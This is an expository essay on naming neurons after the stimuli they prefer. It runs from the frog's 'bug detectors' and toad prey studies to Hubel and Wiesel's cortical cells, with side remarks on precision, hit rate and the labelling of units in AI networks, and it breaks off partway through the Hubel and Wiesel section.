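# From bug detectors to grandmother cells: naming neurons by the stimuli they prefer

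## How a neuron gets a name and what the name claims

Neuroscientists often name a nerve cell after whatever makes it fire most. Since the 1950s they have described bug detectors in the frog, edge detectors in the cat and face cells in the monkey, and they have argued about whether people have grandmother cells, single cells that each fire only for one familiar person or thing. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now name elements inside AI models in much the same way. Most of the classic names came from experiments with a few simple stimuli, such as spots, bars, gratings or a cut-out shape against a bright screen. Animals rarely see such things in isolation outside the laboratory, so a name is partly a prediction about how the cell will respond to ordinary scenes. Some of these predictions have been much more accurate than others.

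### Recording from one cell

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends signals along its fibre as brief electrical pulses, called impulses or spikes. When it does so, physiologists say that the cell fires. The impulses in one fibre are all alike, so the information lies in how many arrive and when. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) described how he and C. H. Graham set out in 1931 to record from single fibres in the eye of the horseshoe crab. They frayed the optic nerve into thin strands and split these until only one active fibre remained. Stronger light on the facet that supplied the fibre made the impulses more frequent but no larger. The cell fired fastest just after the light came on and then settled to a slower rate, so even this simple cell responded more to change than to steady light.

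Cells in the brain do not lend themselves to fraying. Experimenters there use a microelectrode, a metal wire or glass tube with a tip fine enough to sit beside a single cell and pick up the small change in voltage each time it fires. An amplifier puts the impulses on a screen and through a loudspeaker. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes the tungsten electrode he developed for the purpose, and recalls hearing one cell go off "like a machine gun" over the monitor. The experimenter shows the animal one thing after another and listens. Whatever anyone has concluded about what a cell detects began as a count of those impulses. (The word "unit" covers any single element whose activity a researcher measures, whether a nerve cell or one element of an artificial network.)

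### Receptive field, tuning and preferred stimulus

A visual cell responds to only part of what the eye sees. Hartline found that in frogs, small movements of a spot or shadow could fire an optic nerve fibre if they fell within a particular patch of the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. This patch, which covered about a square millimetre, is the fibre's receptive field. Stephen Kuffler later showed that in the cat, light in the centre of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring quiets it, or the other way round. So the term now covers a region together with a pattern of weights over it, positive where light raises the firing and negative where light lowers it. As Hubel recounts, a spot that just fills the centre works better than light over the whole field. This is because the positive and negative effects largely cancel when the whole field is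 lit.

Tuning is how a unit's response changes as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, describe the standard tool, the tuning curve, which plots a cell's average firing rate against that property. For example, an experimenter might show a bar at different angles to a cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and count the impulses at each angle. The plot will often be a hump, and the angle at its peak is the cell's preferred angle. More generally, "preferred" is a figure of speech for the stimulus that produces the strongest response among those tested.

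Butts and Goldman point out that researchers commonly label cells by the peak of the tuning curve, which in effect identifies each cell with a single stimulus. That label leaves out a lot, including the width of the curve and how much the cell fires to other stimuli. The curve is also flat at its peak, so small changes in the stimulus there hardly alter the firing. A cell with little noise in its responses can give its best information about fine differences between stimuli on the slopes of the curve.

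David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the stimuli that made neurons respond most strongly so that they could compare successive stages of the cat's visual pathway. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) explained that the patterns of light most effective at one stage may not be the most effective at the next. Differences between the best patterns at each stage should therefore show what each stage adds.

### The naming rule

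*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), published the same year, gives the clearest statement of how to get from a best stimulus to a name. The group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded from the frog's optic nerve. According to the paper's summary, they looked for the sort of stimulus that caused the largest activity in one fibre, and then for the aspect of it that excited the fibre, such that variations in everything else made little difference. They took each fibre to measure how much a stimulus has of "that quality which excites the fiber maximally", and they named the quality. They ended up with detectors of contrast, convexity, moving edges and dimming, and said they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers".

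This rule is better than its reputation might suggest. It requires more than finding the stimulus that evokes the strongest response, because the search for the exciting aspect also tests invariance, or whether the response stays the same when irrelevant properties such as the lighting change. The group also wanted a wide range of stimuli, including things a frog would eat and things it would flee, because laws found with small spots of light might be true but misleading.

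The rule describes a fibre with a word rather than a measurement. Lettvin and colleagues thought it hardly possible to work through the cases one by one, because describing a moving pattern takes so many independent variables. To study curvature alone, they would have had to try at least every arrangement of three spots, moving in a large variety of ways. They preferred to state what the fibre did as simply as they could, in terms of the quality it seemed to detect. They also confined their interpretation to the frog.

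Other researchers extended the practice to other animals. When Mollon's *Neural Analysis* appeared in 1977, the catalogue of "feature detectors" in the major senses was already very long. A feature detector is a unit whose strong response researchers take as a signal that a particular feature is present. Researchers are still naming neurons this way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) gives short verbal descriptions to neurons in two visual areas of the macaque monkey, V1 and the higher area V4. It tests the descriptions by generating new images from them, using a method that includes computer models of the neurons, known as digital twins. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, images made from the description of what activates the cell drove it above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images. Random images did so for about 10% of them.

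### Four things a name can mean

Calling a cell a bug detector means, at the least, that of the stimuli tried, a bug or something like one drew the most impulses. Whether this is true depends heavily on the choice of stimuli. As Mollon observed, the experimenter can never know that the list of stimuli is complete, since an untried one might draw an equal or stronger response. In 1971, for example, a team recording from the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys reported some cells that responded only to one class of the monkeys' calls, or to calls that sounded very similar. A more thorough study two years later found that a given cell usually responded to more than one class.

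Researchers who call a cell a bug detector might be making the stronger claim that it fires to nearly all bugs, at any distance and in any light. The hit rate measures this. It is the share of cases of the labelled thing that make the unit respond. A strong response to one dummy bug in one session is weak evidence for a high hit rate.

Or they might mean that when the cell fires, there is usually a bug. The measure of this is precision, the share of the unit's responses that occur when the labelled thing is present. It should be measured on natural input, meaning what the unit receives in ordinary use, such as scenes for a frog or ordinary text or images for an AI model. I suspect most people take the word "detector" to mean something like this.

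Finally, they might mean that the brain uses the cell to detect bugs, so that the frog's strike at a fly depends on this cell's firing. Showing this requires evidence about what the rest of the brain does with the signal, which counting one cell's impulses cannot provide.

People easily confuse these meanings, and a check on one can miss a failure in another, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows with a simulation.

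The 2025 paper examines labels for units in artificial networks, starting from an idealised unit that fires for only one concept. Precision fell by 0.5 when the label left out cases that belonged to the concept, and the hit rate fell by 0.5 when the label included cases that did not belong. In each case, the other measure did not change. (The paper calls our hit rate "precision" and our precision "recall".) Reporting only one of the two numbers can therefore give a perfect score to a label that is too narrow or too broad.

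Researchers often check a label by showing human raters the inputs that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether the description fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this method ignores the unit's weaker responses and doesn't test whether everything that fits the description makes the unit fire. Generating images from a description, as in the macaque work, tests whether things that fit the description drive the cell, but it doesn't measure how often other things drive it.

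### Rare things and false alarms

Precision, the share of a cell's firings that the labelled thing causes, matters most when that thing is rare. If a cell fires for 90% of bugs and 2% of other events, and one event in 1,000 is a bug, then over 1,000 events it will fire about 0.9 times for a bug and about 20 times for something else. Its precision is 0.9/20.9, or about 4%.

In general, if h is the hit rate, f the share of other events that make the cell fire, and b the share of events that are bugs, then

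precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

With b this small, the precision depends almost entirely on f. A perfect hit rate would raise it only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half the firings to be correct, f would have to drop from 2% to about 0.09%.

Now take the same cell into a laboratory where half the test stimuli are bugs.

| | 1,000 ordinary events | 1,000 test trials, half of them bugs |
|---|---|---|
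| Bugs | 1 | 500 |
| Firings to bugs | 0.9 | 450 |
| Firings to other things | about 20 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | about 4% | about 98% |

The cell is the same in both settings, but bugs are 500 times as common in the test set as in the pond, so the precision measured on the test set applies only there. Small experiments can also hide the problem by chance. An experimenter who shows this cell 50 things other than bugs should expect one false alarm on average, but more than a third of the time will see none.

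Plain accuracy, the share of events on which the cell correctly fires or stays silent, is a poor measure here. Our cell scores 98% on ordinary events, but a cell that never fired would score 99.9%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports the same problem in simulations, where a faulty label with missing cases lowered accuracy by only 0.0005 for a unit active on one input in 1,000.

So far the example treats all "other events" alike, which makes the cell's task look too easy. A drifting seed or the shadow of a leaf shares some of a bug's features, so it is harder to ignore than a blank screen. Horace Barlow, a physiologist who had recorded from the frog's retina, wrote in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that the central puzzle is "the ability not to respond accidentally or spuriously to incidental stimuli" that contain some of the pattern's features, rather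 than how a cell responds to one specific pattern. Without such noise, he added, pattern recognition presents no difficulty.

Barlow also proposed a wiring scheme, based on his work with William Levick on rabbit retinal cells that fire to movement in one direction. A cell can respond across many positions by adding up inputs from many places. He suggested that an inhibitory cell stops it from firing to the wrong stimuli by vetoing the response when the stimulus lacks a required feature. He stressed that generalising and being specific are logically quite different operations. If he was right, a cell's hit rate and its false alarms may depend on different connections, so a good hit rate is weak evidence of good precision.

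A cell with 4% precision may still be useful. Barlow suggested that the strength of a cell's firing might signal a degree of certainty, according to how improbable the events in the eye would be if the feature were absent. In his example of a swing door in a dark house, whether to put out a hand depends on what one sees, how likely the door was to be shut in the first place, and how much it hurts to walk into it. The eye has to supply only the first of these. Similarly, one firing of the imaginary bug cell raises the chance of a bug from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23, and a frog that loses little by snapping at nothing could do well on those odds. But the name "bug detector" is wrong if it means that a firing indicates a bug.

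### Why experimenters used simple stimuli

Even if natural input is what counts, experimenters had good reasons to use spots and bars. Rust and Movshon (2005) give the fullest defence of them in *In praise of artifice*. An experimenter can vary a bar's angle while holding its length, brightness and position fixed, and so test a definite hypothesis about the cell. A photograph does not allow this because its parts are correlated with one another. When a cell fires to a photograph, the cause may be the feature the experimenter has in mind or something that tends to appear alongside it.

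Simple stimuli are also easy to repeat exactly. A cell's response varies from one showing to the next, so researchers must average over many identical showings to get a reliable figure.

Recording time also limits how many stimuli an experimenter can test. Hubel knew before he began working with Wiesel that they would need to record from single cells for many hours, with the animal's eyes immobilised. One especially stable recording lasted nine hours, and for three or four of those they "got absolutely nowhere". Suppose a cell's response depends on five properties of a bar, such as its position, angle, length, colour and speed, and the experimenter wants to try ten values of each. Testing all 100,000 combinations at one per second, with no repeats or rest, would take almost 28 hours, about three times as long as that recording. Experimenters had to limit the stimuli they tested, and a short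 list of bars and spots that could be varied one property at a time was a sensible choice.

Rust and Movshon allow that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin studying cells in higher areas, where nobody yet knows the circuitry. For V1, they would build the model of a cell using artificial stimuli, then judge it by how well it predicts the cell's responses to natural ones.

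## The frog's "bug detector"

Frogs hunt by sight. Lettvin and colleagues noted that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat. It does not turn its eyes to follow prey, and it escapes enemies by jumping towards darker places. If an animal hunts on so few cues, cells in the eye might be able to pick them out before any signal reaches the brain. Two groups of researchers, one in 1953 and the other in 1959, thought they had found the cells that do this, but they chose different cells.

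Both groups studied ganglion cells, the last in the retina's chain of cells. Their fibres make up the optic nerve, so everything the brain receives from the eye passes through them. A frog has about half a million ganglion cells.

### Barlow's fly detectors

Hartline had already sorted the frog's ganglion cells into three kinds by shining a small spot of light into each cell's receptive field. On cells fire while the spot is on, off cells fire when it goes out, and on-off cells fire briefly when it comes on and again when it goes out. Barlow studied how parts of the field interact, using retinas removed from the eye. In off cells the effects add up, so taking light away from the edge of the field strengthens the response to taking it away from the centre. In on-off cells the effects oppose each other. Light in the centre produces several impulses, but far fewer if another light comes on at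 the far edge of the field. An on-off cell therefore responds much more to uneven light across its field than to a change that covers the whole field.

A fly should be a good stimulus for such a cell, since it darkens a small patch without changing the surroundings. Barlow also found that on-off cells were extremely sensitive to movement, and that their fields were about as wide as a fly appears at a frog's striking distance. (Lettvin's group later put the width at about 12 degrees, which would fit a fly one centimetre long about five centimetres away.) He found it hard to avoid concluding that these cells act as fly detectors. He had tested them with spots of light, and relied on what he knew about frogs to link the responses to flies.

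In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) explained the reasoning behind such names. Certain classes of stimuli reliably trigger certain actions in an animal, and early sensory cells may serve to separate these "passwords" from everything else. People have no everyday word for the things a frog snaps at, so an experimenter who thinks in terms of human sensations could record from the right cell and miss what it does. Barlow called these things "snapworthy objects" and still thought the on-off cells might detect them.

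He also distinguished sorting stimuli from deciding to act on them, a distinction often lost in later arguments about the frog. Using the example of scratching, he pointed out that the decision to act depends on the state and needs of the whole animal, so nobody should expect to find it in a cell near the start of the pathway. Such a cell could do a preliminary sorting into things worth acting on and things not. By this standard, a fly detector need not make the frog snap, but it should separate flies from other things.

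### Discs on magnets

Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts left the eye in the frog. The animal lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where frogs keep still, and the group put an electrode into the optic nerve or the optic tectum, the midbrain region where the nerve's fibres end. The eye faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across and painted a matt silvery grey. Small magnets held objects against the inner surface, and the experimenter moved the objects by sliding a larger magnet over the outside. On this surface, one degree of the frog's view corresponds to about three millimetres.

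The fibres fell into four groups.

| Name given in 1959 | Width of receptive field | What makes the fibre fire | Effect of a brief darkness on sustained firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | About 2° | A sharp edge of any shape that moves into the field, even after it stops | Firing resumes when the light returns |
| Net convexity | Somewhat larger, for example 7° | A small dark object that moves into the field, even after it stops | Firing ends for good |
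| Moving edge | About 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | No sustained firing |
| Net dimming | About 15° | A fall in the light, or a large dark object | Darkness itself makes the fibre fire |

Fibres of the contrast and convexity groups are thin and conduct slowly, and they outnumber those of the other two groups by 30 to 1. The researchers thought the convexity fibres were the most remarkable in the nerve and tested them in the most detail.

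These fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting. A dark object up to 3 degrees across made them fire as it crossed the field, and if it stopped inside the field they kept firing for a long time. A straight edge had no effect, moving or still. When the experimenters moved a dark square, 8 degrees on a side, through a 7-degree field with one edge leading, the fibre did not fire. It fired well when they moved the same square with a corner leading, which changed only the shape of the leading boundary.

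The fibre also fired more as the object's boundary became more sharply curved, up to the point where the object was about half as wide as the receptive field. The response to a passing object began to weaken when the object was smaller than about 1 degree, but the fibre still fired steadily when a very small object entered the field and stopped. The smallest effective object was less than three minutes of arc across, or roughly 0.15 millimetres on the hemisphere. Jerky movement produced a stronger response than smooth movement if the jerks came more than half a second apart, and a shift that the experimenters could barely see raised the firing markedly.

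The amount of contrast made little difference, but the edge had to be sharp. A disc with a very dark centre that faded gradually into the background produced much less firing than a plain grey disc only slightly darker than the background. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no firing, unless they were raised enough to cast a slight shadow.

The group also moved patterns of dots or checks through the field. When the whole pattern moved together, the fibre fired little or not at all, but when one dot moved differently from the others, the fibre responded to that dot as if it were moving alone. Two or three separate spots moving together had less effect than a single larger spot. The effective stimulus was therefore something close to a fly walking about on a surface, stopping and starting, which explains the nickname "bug perceiver".

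### Two insect names for different cells

Lettvin and colleagues identified Barlow's on-off cells, the "fly detectors" of 1953, with their moving-edge fibres. Their "bug perceivers" of 1959 were a different type of cell, the convexity fibres. The 1959 results also suggest that "fly detector" is a poor name for the on-off cell, because it would respond to large moving objects as well as to flies. A moving-edge fibre fires when any visible edge crosses its field, whether black on white or white on black, and the length of the edge makes little difference over a wide range. An object more than about 5 degrees wide draws one response with its front edge and another with its back edge.

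Barlow and Lettvin's group each gave the insect name to the best candidate among the cells that their stimuli could reveal. Barlow's use of bright spots may explain why he did not single out the convexity fibres. These fibres barely respond to things lighter than the background and ignore general changes in lighting, so bright spots would probably have left most of them silent. Lettvin's group found responses like those of Hartline's on, on-off and off cells in their other three fibre types, but named no earlier counterpart for the convexity fibres.

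A real fly would probably fire several kinds of fibre at once. Lettvin and colleagues found that each of the four groups of fibres ends in its own layer of the tectum, and that each layer contains a complete map of the retina, aligned with the other three. A tectal cell with branches in all four layers could therefore receive four different signals about the same point in the image. The group called this combination a "fourfold signature" and suggested that the brain might use it to tell where one object ends and another begins. Maturana later proposed that combinations of ganglion cell signals, with further processing, define the frog's categories of objects, in which case the brain may not need a bug perceiver in the eye.

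Barlow expressed doubts about the names in a 1964 paper with R. M. Hill and William Levick on cells in the rabbit's retina. They agreed closely with the ideas of Lettvin's group but added, in a passage that Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* reprints, that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units." The rabbit work offers a different style of name. Barlow and Levick (1965) called a cell "directionally selective" if it fires vigorously when an object crosses its field one way and little or not at all when it crosses the other way. Anyone can check whether the name fits a cell by moving an object back and forth across its field. Barlow and Levick also found that a map of the field made with stationary spots did not predict the preferred direction, so they had their own reasons to agree with Lettvin's group that spots were not enough.

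Unlike "bug perceiver", which Lettvin and colleagues offered only as a tempting name, their formal name, "net convexity detector", comes with such a test, and the square passes it. But the fibre may not be measuring curvature. Suppose that darkness in the centre of the field excites the cell and darkness in the surrounding ring suppresses it. A straight edge that has just reached the centre covers half of the ring, whereas a corner covers only a quarter. The corner would produce more firing, although nothing in the cell measures the shape of a boundary. Later researchers attributed the size preferences of these retinal cells to this kind of opposition between centre and surround. "Small dark object" may therefore be a safer description than "convexity".

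Findings in other animals also weakened the case for the insect part of the name. Mollon observed that cells like Barlow's fly detectors had since been found in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates. If animals with quite different diets have such cells, their presence in a frog is weak evidence that they exist for catching insects, though frogs might still use them to find flies.

### A photograph of grass and flowers

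Lettvin's group tested a convexity fibre on something like a natural scene. They waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, as seen from a frog's height, about seven inches from the eye, and the fibre did not respond. They then held the picture still and used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1 degree across, over the part of it that lay in the receptive field. The response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together, the response disappeared.

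A photograph of grass is full of small dark shapes with sharp edges, and waving it sweeps them across the receptive field, yet they did not set the fibre off. The comparison between the loose object and the fixed one is stronger evidence, because the same object crosses the same part of the field both times and only its movement relative to its surroundings differs. The test therefore shows that the fibre can stay silent when a detailed scene shifts as a whole, as happens when the frog moves.

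In a real meadow, blades of grass, seed heads and shadows move separately in the breeze, and when a frog moves, nearby stems shift across the image faster than distant ones. A flat photograph moved in one piece has no such relative motion. In the group's own experiment with dots, one dot that moved differently from the rest was enough to make the fibre fire, so a bobbing seed of the right size would probably trigger it as well as a fly would.

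So the exhibit shows that one fly-sized dummy can fire the cell and that one large class of irrelevant events does not. It doesn't measure the cell's precision, which, as with the imaginary bug cell, depends on how often it fires to all the other things in a pond. Lettvin and colleagues report no count of impulses for the photograph, and no other object moved in it. In a companion paper, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, they limited their account to silhouettes and called it incomplete because it left out colour and shading.

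The label may still be reasonable. Frogs snap at dangled meat, so perhaps a "bug", to a frog, is just a small thing that moves by itself. If so, a cell that fires to a bobbing seed is making the same mistake as the whole animal, and that mistake doesn't count against the label. Researchers can test this idea in the lab. If the cell detects prey in the frog's own sense, its firing should rise and fall with the frog's readiness to hunt.

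### Worms and antiworms

Toads were good subjects for this test because they are more selective than Lettvin's description of the frog would suggest. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a zoologist at the University of Kassel, showed them moving cardboard stripes. Toads readily hunt a stripe that moves along its own length, as a worm does. They mostly ignore the same stripe when it moves at right angles to its length, an arrangement Ewert called the antiworm. The preference holds whichever way the stripe crosses the toad's view, at different speeds, and whether the stripe is darker or lighter than the background. Young toads reared in the laboratory show the same preference even though they have never encountered prey.

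A worm and an antiworm of the same length are both small moving objects with the same area and the same corners. A cell that fires equally to both may deserve the name "small moving object detector", but its firing does not distinguish the worm, which the toad treats as prey, from the antiworm.

Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls, who studied the ganglion cells of frogs and toads in detail, concluded that no class of these cells meets the standard for a prey-specific detector, though they thought the cells send the brain information important for perception. Later researchers adopted their class names, R1 to R4. Judging by field size and preferred objects, R2 is the nearest match to the convexity fibres of the 1959 paper, R3 to the moving-edge fibres and R4 to the dimming fibres. In the 1959 paper, a brief darkness permanently ends the firing of the convexity fibres but not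 of the contrast fibres. Some later accounts reverse this, attributing the erasable response to R1, with a field 2 to 3 degrees wide, and not to R2, with a field of 4 to 6 degrees.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual*, compared these classes with the behaviour of the common toad. They started with a black square, 2.5 millimetres on a side, which looked 2 degrees wide to the toad. They lengthened it in steps to ten times its original length, either along its path to make worms or across it to make antiworms. The toad kept turning to follow the stripe as it circled, and the number of turns per minute measured how prey-like the stripe was. For example, a stripe moving at 20 degrees per second covers 1,200 degrees in a minute, so a toad that follows it throughout in 40-degree turns will make 30 turns.

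The group had scores from 20 toads. It also had recordings from 10 cells in each of the classes R2, R3 and R4, about 20 cells in each of the classes T5.1 and T5.2 in the tectum, and 21 cells of class TH3 in the pretectal region, just in front of the tectum. For each class, the group calculated the correlation between the curve of firing against stripe length and the curve for the toads' turning. A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape.

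| Cell class | Where it lies | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Pretectal region | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

From the worm column alone, all six classes would look like prey detectors. The classes differ in their responses to antiworms, which interested the toads steadily less as the stripe grew longer. R3, the later name for Barlow's fly detector, followed this decline poorly. R2 followed it fairly well, which gives some support to Lettvin's group. Ewert and colleagues agreed with that group that the sorting of shapes starts in the retina.

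It would be a mistake to read much into the gap between 0.8 and 0.9, given only five lengths of stripe in each series. Correlation also compares the shapes of two curves and ignores how far they fall. A cell whose firing dropped from 30 impulses a second to 25 as the antiworm grew could score as well as a cell that fell silent, but a toad could hardly rely on so small a drop. For this reason the group also compared each worm directly with the antiworm of the same length, using the measure

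D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the response to the worm and A the response to the antiworm. D is 1 if the cell fires only to the worm and 0 if it fires equally to both. The imaginary cell that drops only to 25 would have a D of about 0.09 if it still fired at 30 to a worm of that length. Here too T5.2 came closest to the toads' own choices.

Ewert and colleagues called T5.2 cells selective for prey-like stripes but not specific to them, and warned that the cells might have other properties nobody had yet measured. They thought T5.2 firing roughly reflects the probability that an object is prey, which is close to Barlow's suggestion that firing might express a degree of certainty.

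Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls wrote in a 1976 review that if neither retinal nor tectal cells could serve as a "master unit" for recognising prey, researchers would have to look for some other link between cells and behaviour. Ewert's group replied that the review had misreported their data. The review gave 8 degrees as the peak of the toads' response to antiworms, when in fact the response fell continuously, and it credited the group with finding a close match between T5.1 and behaviour, which they had never found. The two sides disagreed about the tectum, but neither believed that the retina contains a cell specific to prey.

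### How the toad rejects the antiworm

Ewert's group later recorded from T5.2 cells in freely moving toads. When a bar 20 millimetres long crossed the receptive field as a worm, the cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards it. When the same bar crossed as an antiworm, the cell fired very weakly and the toad stayed put. The researchers then used a second electrode to destroy part of the pretectal region on the same side of the brain. Shortly afterwards, the same cell fired strongly to the antiworm, and the toad turned to hunt it.

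In these experiments, tectal cells on the damaged side fired more strongly and began to respond to large objects and moving textures that had not affected them before. Toads went after images that moved only because the toads themselves had moved, and they could no longer judge distance. The damage probably removed inhibition from TH3 cells, which respond well to stripes that extend across their direction of movement and normally inhibit T5.2 cells. The toad seems to have something like the veto that Barlow proposed, much of it coming from outside the tectum.

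The toad's visual system bears on the original label "bug detector" because it separates prey from other moving things by a comparison made after the signals have left the eye. A researcher recording from the optic nerve would not find the result of that comparison, however good the stimuli.

Size raises a similar problem. Within limits, toads choose prey by its real size, while ganglion cells respond to the angle it takes up in the view. A 5-millimetre fly 8 centimetres away and a 6-centimetre bird a metre away both take up about 3.5 degrees, half of a 7-degree field, so a retinal cell with no information about distance cannot distinguish them. T5.2 cells do respond according to real size in freely moving toads, but not in toads paralysed with a drug.

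Even T5.2 cells are not quite worm detectors, because they respond very weakly in toads that have just eaten their fill and in hungry toads during the mating season. Little or no response could therefore mean that there is no worm or that the toad is not interested in worms. The tests also used black stripes and squares on plain backgrounds, whereas real worms bend and live among twigs on the forest floor. "Prey-selective" therefore means that the cells prefer worm-like stripes to other rectangles.

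### Retinal cells and moving scenes

Although work on the toad placed the recognition of prey outside the eye, research on other animals supported part of the 1959 description. Bence Ölveczky, Stephen Baccus and Markus Meister reported in 2003 that some ganglion cells in salamanders and rabbits respond to motion in the centre of the field only if the wider surroundings move differently. Eyes are never completely still, so the whole image constantly drifts across the retina, and these cells don't respond to that drift. Lettvin's group had seen the same effect when they moved the photograph and the fly together. The later experiments showed it under controlled conditions and gave the cells a more general name, object-motion detectors.

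In 2012 Zhang and colleagues described a cell in the mouse, the W3 cell, that resembles the bug perceiver even more closely. It responds to very small moving objects, but only when the background is still or featureless, because motion elsewhere in the view strongly inhibits it. The cells did not respond to most common visual stimuli. After surveying naturalistic stimuli, the researchers suggested that W3 cells might warn the mouse of birds of prey overhead, since a distant hawk against the sky is a small dark object moving over a plain background.

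A small dark moving spot is a good stimulus for both the frog's convexity fibre and the mouse's W3 cell, but one group of researchers interpreted the spot as the frog's prey and the other as the mouse's predator. Both interpretations are plausible. The difference comes from what people know about frogs and mice, not from the cells' tuning.

The basic labels "on" and "off", which every account of the frog's retina starts from, are also not always fixed properties of a cell. Goldin and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, showed ganglion cells natural images with slight random changes in brightness, and worked out which changes increased firing. Some cells responded to an increase in light with one image and to a decrease with another. An experimenter flashing spots on a blank screen would have given each cell a single label. The responses to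 natural images were still orderly and signalled contrast reliably.

Simple stimuli can also make a cell look less selective than it is. *Speed-Selectivity in Retinal Ganglion Cells is Sharpened by Broad Spatial Frequency* (Ravello, Perrinet and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of moving stimulus in the retina of the degu, a South American rodent active by day. Gratings have a single stripe width, while the artificial textures mixed many widths, as natural images do. About two thirds of the cells that responded to motion were more narrowly tuned to speed with the textures. In one cell, the width of the tuning curve fell from 1.76 with gratings to 0.95 with the richest texture, while the preferred speed stayed at about 1.5 millimetres per second across the retina. A label based on that preferred speed would have fit both stimuli, but an estimate from gratings of how often the cell fires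 at other speeds would have been too high. Neither stimulus is a natural scene, but the result suggests that richer input does not always make a label look worse.

Lettvin and colleagues described their dimming fibres as responding to how much the light falls. Murakami, Umemoto and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Computation for Dimming Relative to the Adaptation Level*, studied similar bullfrog cells that keep firing after the light dims. Eyes adapt to the prevailing light, so a drop in brightness can either return the light to the level they have adapted to or take it further below that level. They found that one population of cells signalled both kinds of drop, while another selectively signalled drops away from the adapted level. The name "dimming detector" suits the first population but is too broad for the second, which barely responds to some dimming.

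### Small moving object, prey, detector

"Small moving object" has held up well as a description of what the convexity fibre responds to, with some conditions. The object should be darker than the background, have a sharp edge, fit inside the receptive field and arrive by moving relative to its surroundings. The fibre keeps firing if the object then stops. These conditions came from direct comparisons, such as the corner with the edge and the loose fly with the fixed one. Some cells in salamanders, rabbits and mice respond similarly, so the findings are unlikely to be peculiar to one laboratory's frogs.

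The evidence for "prey" is much weaker. In toads, the cells that best match the animal's choices are in the tectum, and they depend on inhibition from the pretectal region to reject the antiworm. The nearest retinal class shares some of the preference, so the selection probably begins in the eye. Frogs, which Lettvin's group found so easy to fool, may rely more on the retina than toads do. The 1959 experiments cannot settle this because they recorded from fibres without testing whether the same frog would snap at the same object.

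The convexity fibre could well be a "detector" that does the preliminary sorting Barlow had in mind, and that may be all a frog needs. But none of the frog experiments measured the fibre's precision. To measure it, researchers would have to record from convexity fibres while a frog watched film of a real pond edge, and note every insect that crossed each fibre's receptive field and everything else that made the fibre fire.

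## Hubel and Wiesel's bar and edge cells

Lettvin's group chose its stimuli with the frog's food and enemies in mind, but Hubel and Wiesel had no such guide when they began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958. Hubel recalled that people spoke of the cortex as doing "analysis" without spelling out what they meant. He and Wiesel planned to extend Kuffler's work on the retina to the brain by mapping receptive fields with small spots of light, and they discovered the cells' responses to bars and edges by accident.

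### The edge of a glass slide

Hubel and Wiesel used a modified ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking into the eye, to project spots onto the retina of an anaesthetised cat, whose head lay in a holder, facing almost straight up. They made a bright spot by sliding a metal plate with a hole into a slot in the instrument, and a dark spot by using a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. After about a month, the cells still did not respond to spots or rings.

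Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the cell for nine hours. After several fruitless hours, it began to give vague and inconsistent responses to light partway out from the centre of the retina. Then, as they were inserting the glass with the black dot, it suddenly fired very fast. The cell was responding to the faint but sharp shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot. The shadow formed a straight dark line on a light background, and the cell responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of angles.

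Popular versions of the story vary. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light* describes the two men removing a slide from a projector. Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See* (2021) also describes a projector, with a screen in front of the cat. Hubel was explicit that they were inserting the glass and still using the ophthalmoscope, and Scientific American agrees with him. The pair switched to a projector and screen soon afterwards, which may explain the confusion. Wiesel told Nautilus that they solved the puzzle when they thought of changing the angle of the slide's edge, which fits Hubel's account.

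Hubel and Wiesel took months to convince themselves that the cells' preference for particular angles was real. They worried that it was an optical effect, like the vertical rays that appear when you squint at a street lamp. The best evidence against this was that several cells, recorded one after another on the same electrode track, preferred different angles, whereas a flaw in the optics should have favoured the same angle every time.

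For a month, Hubel and Wiesel had not tested the stimulus that worked. An experimenter who gave up on that cell after two hours might have concluded that it did not respond to light.

### Simple cells as weighted sums

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, did not mention the slide. They recorded from several hundred cells in 24 cats and based their findings on 45 cells that they studied for two to nine hours each. Most of these cells had receptive fields with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, as retinal cells do, but the regions lay side by side instead of forming a disc and a surrounding ring. One common type of field had a long, narrow centre, either excitatory or inhibitory, with a region of the opposite kind along each side.

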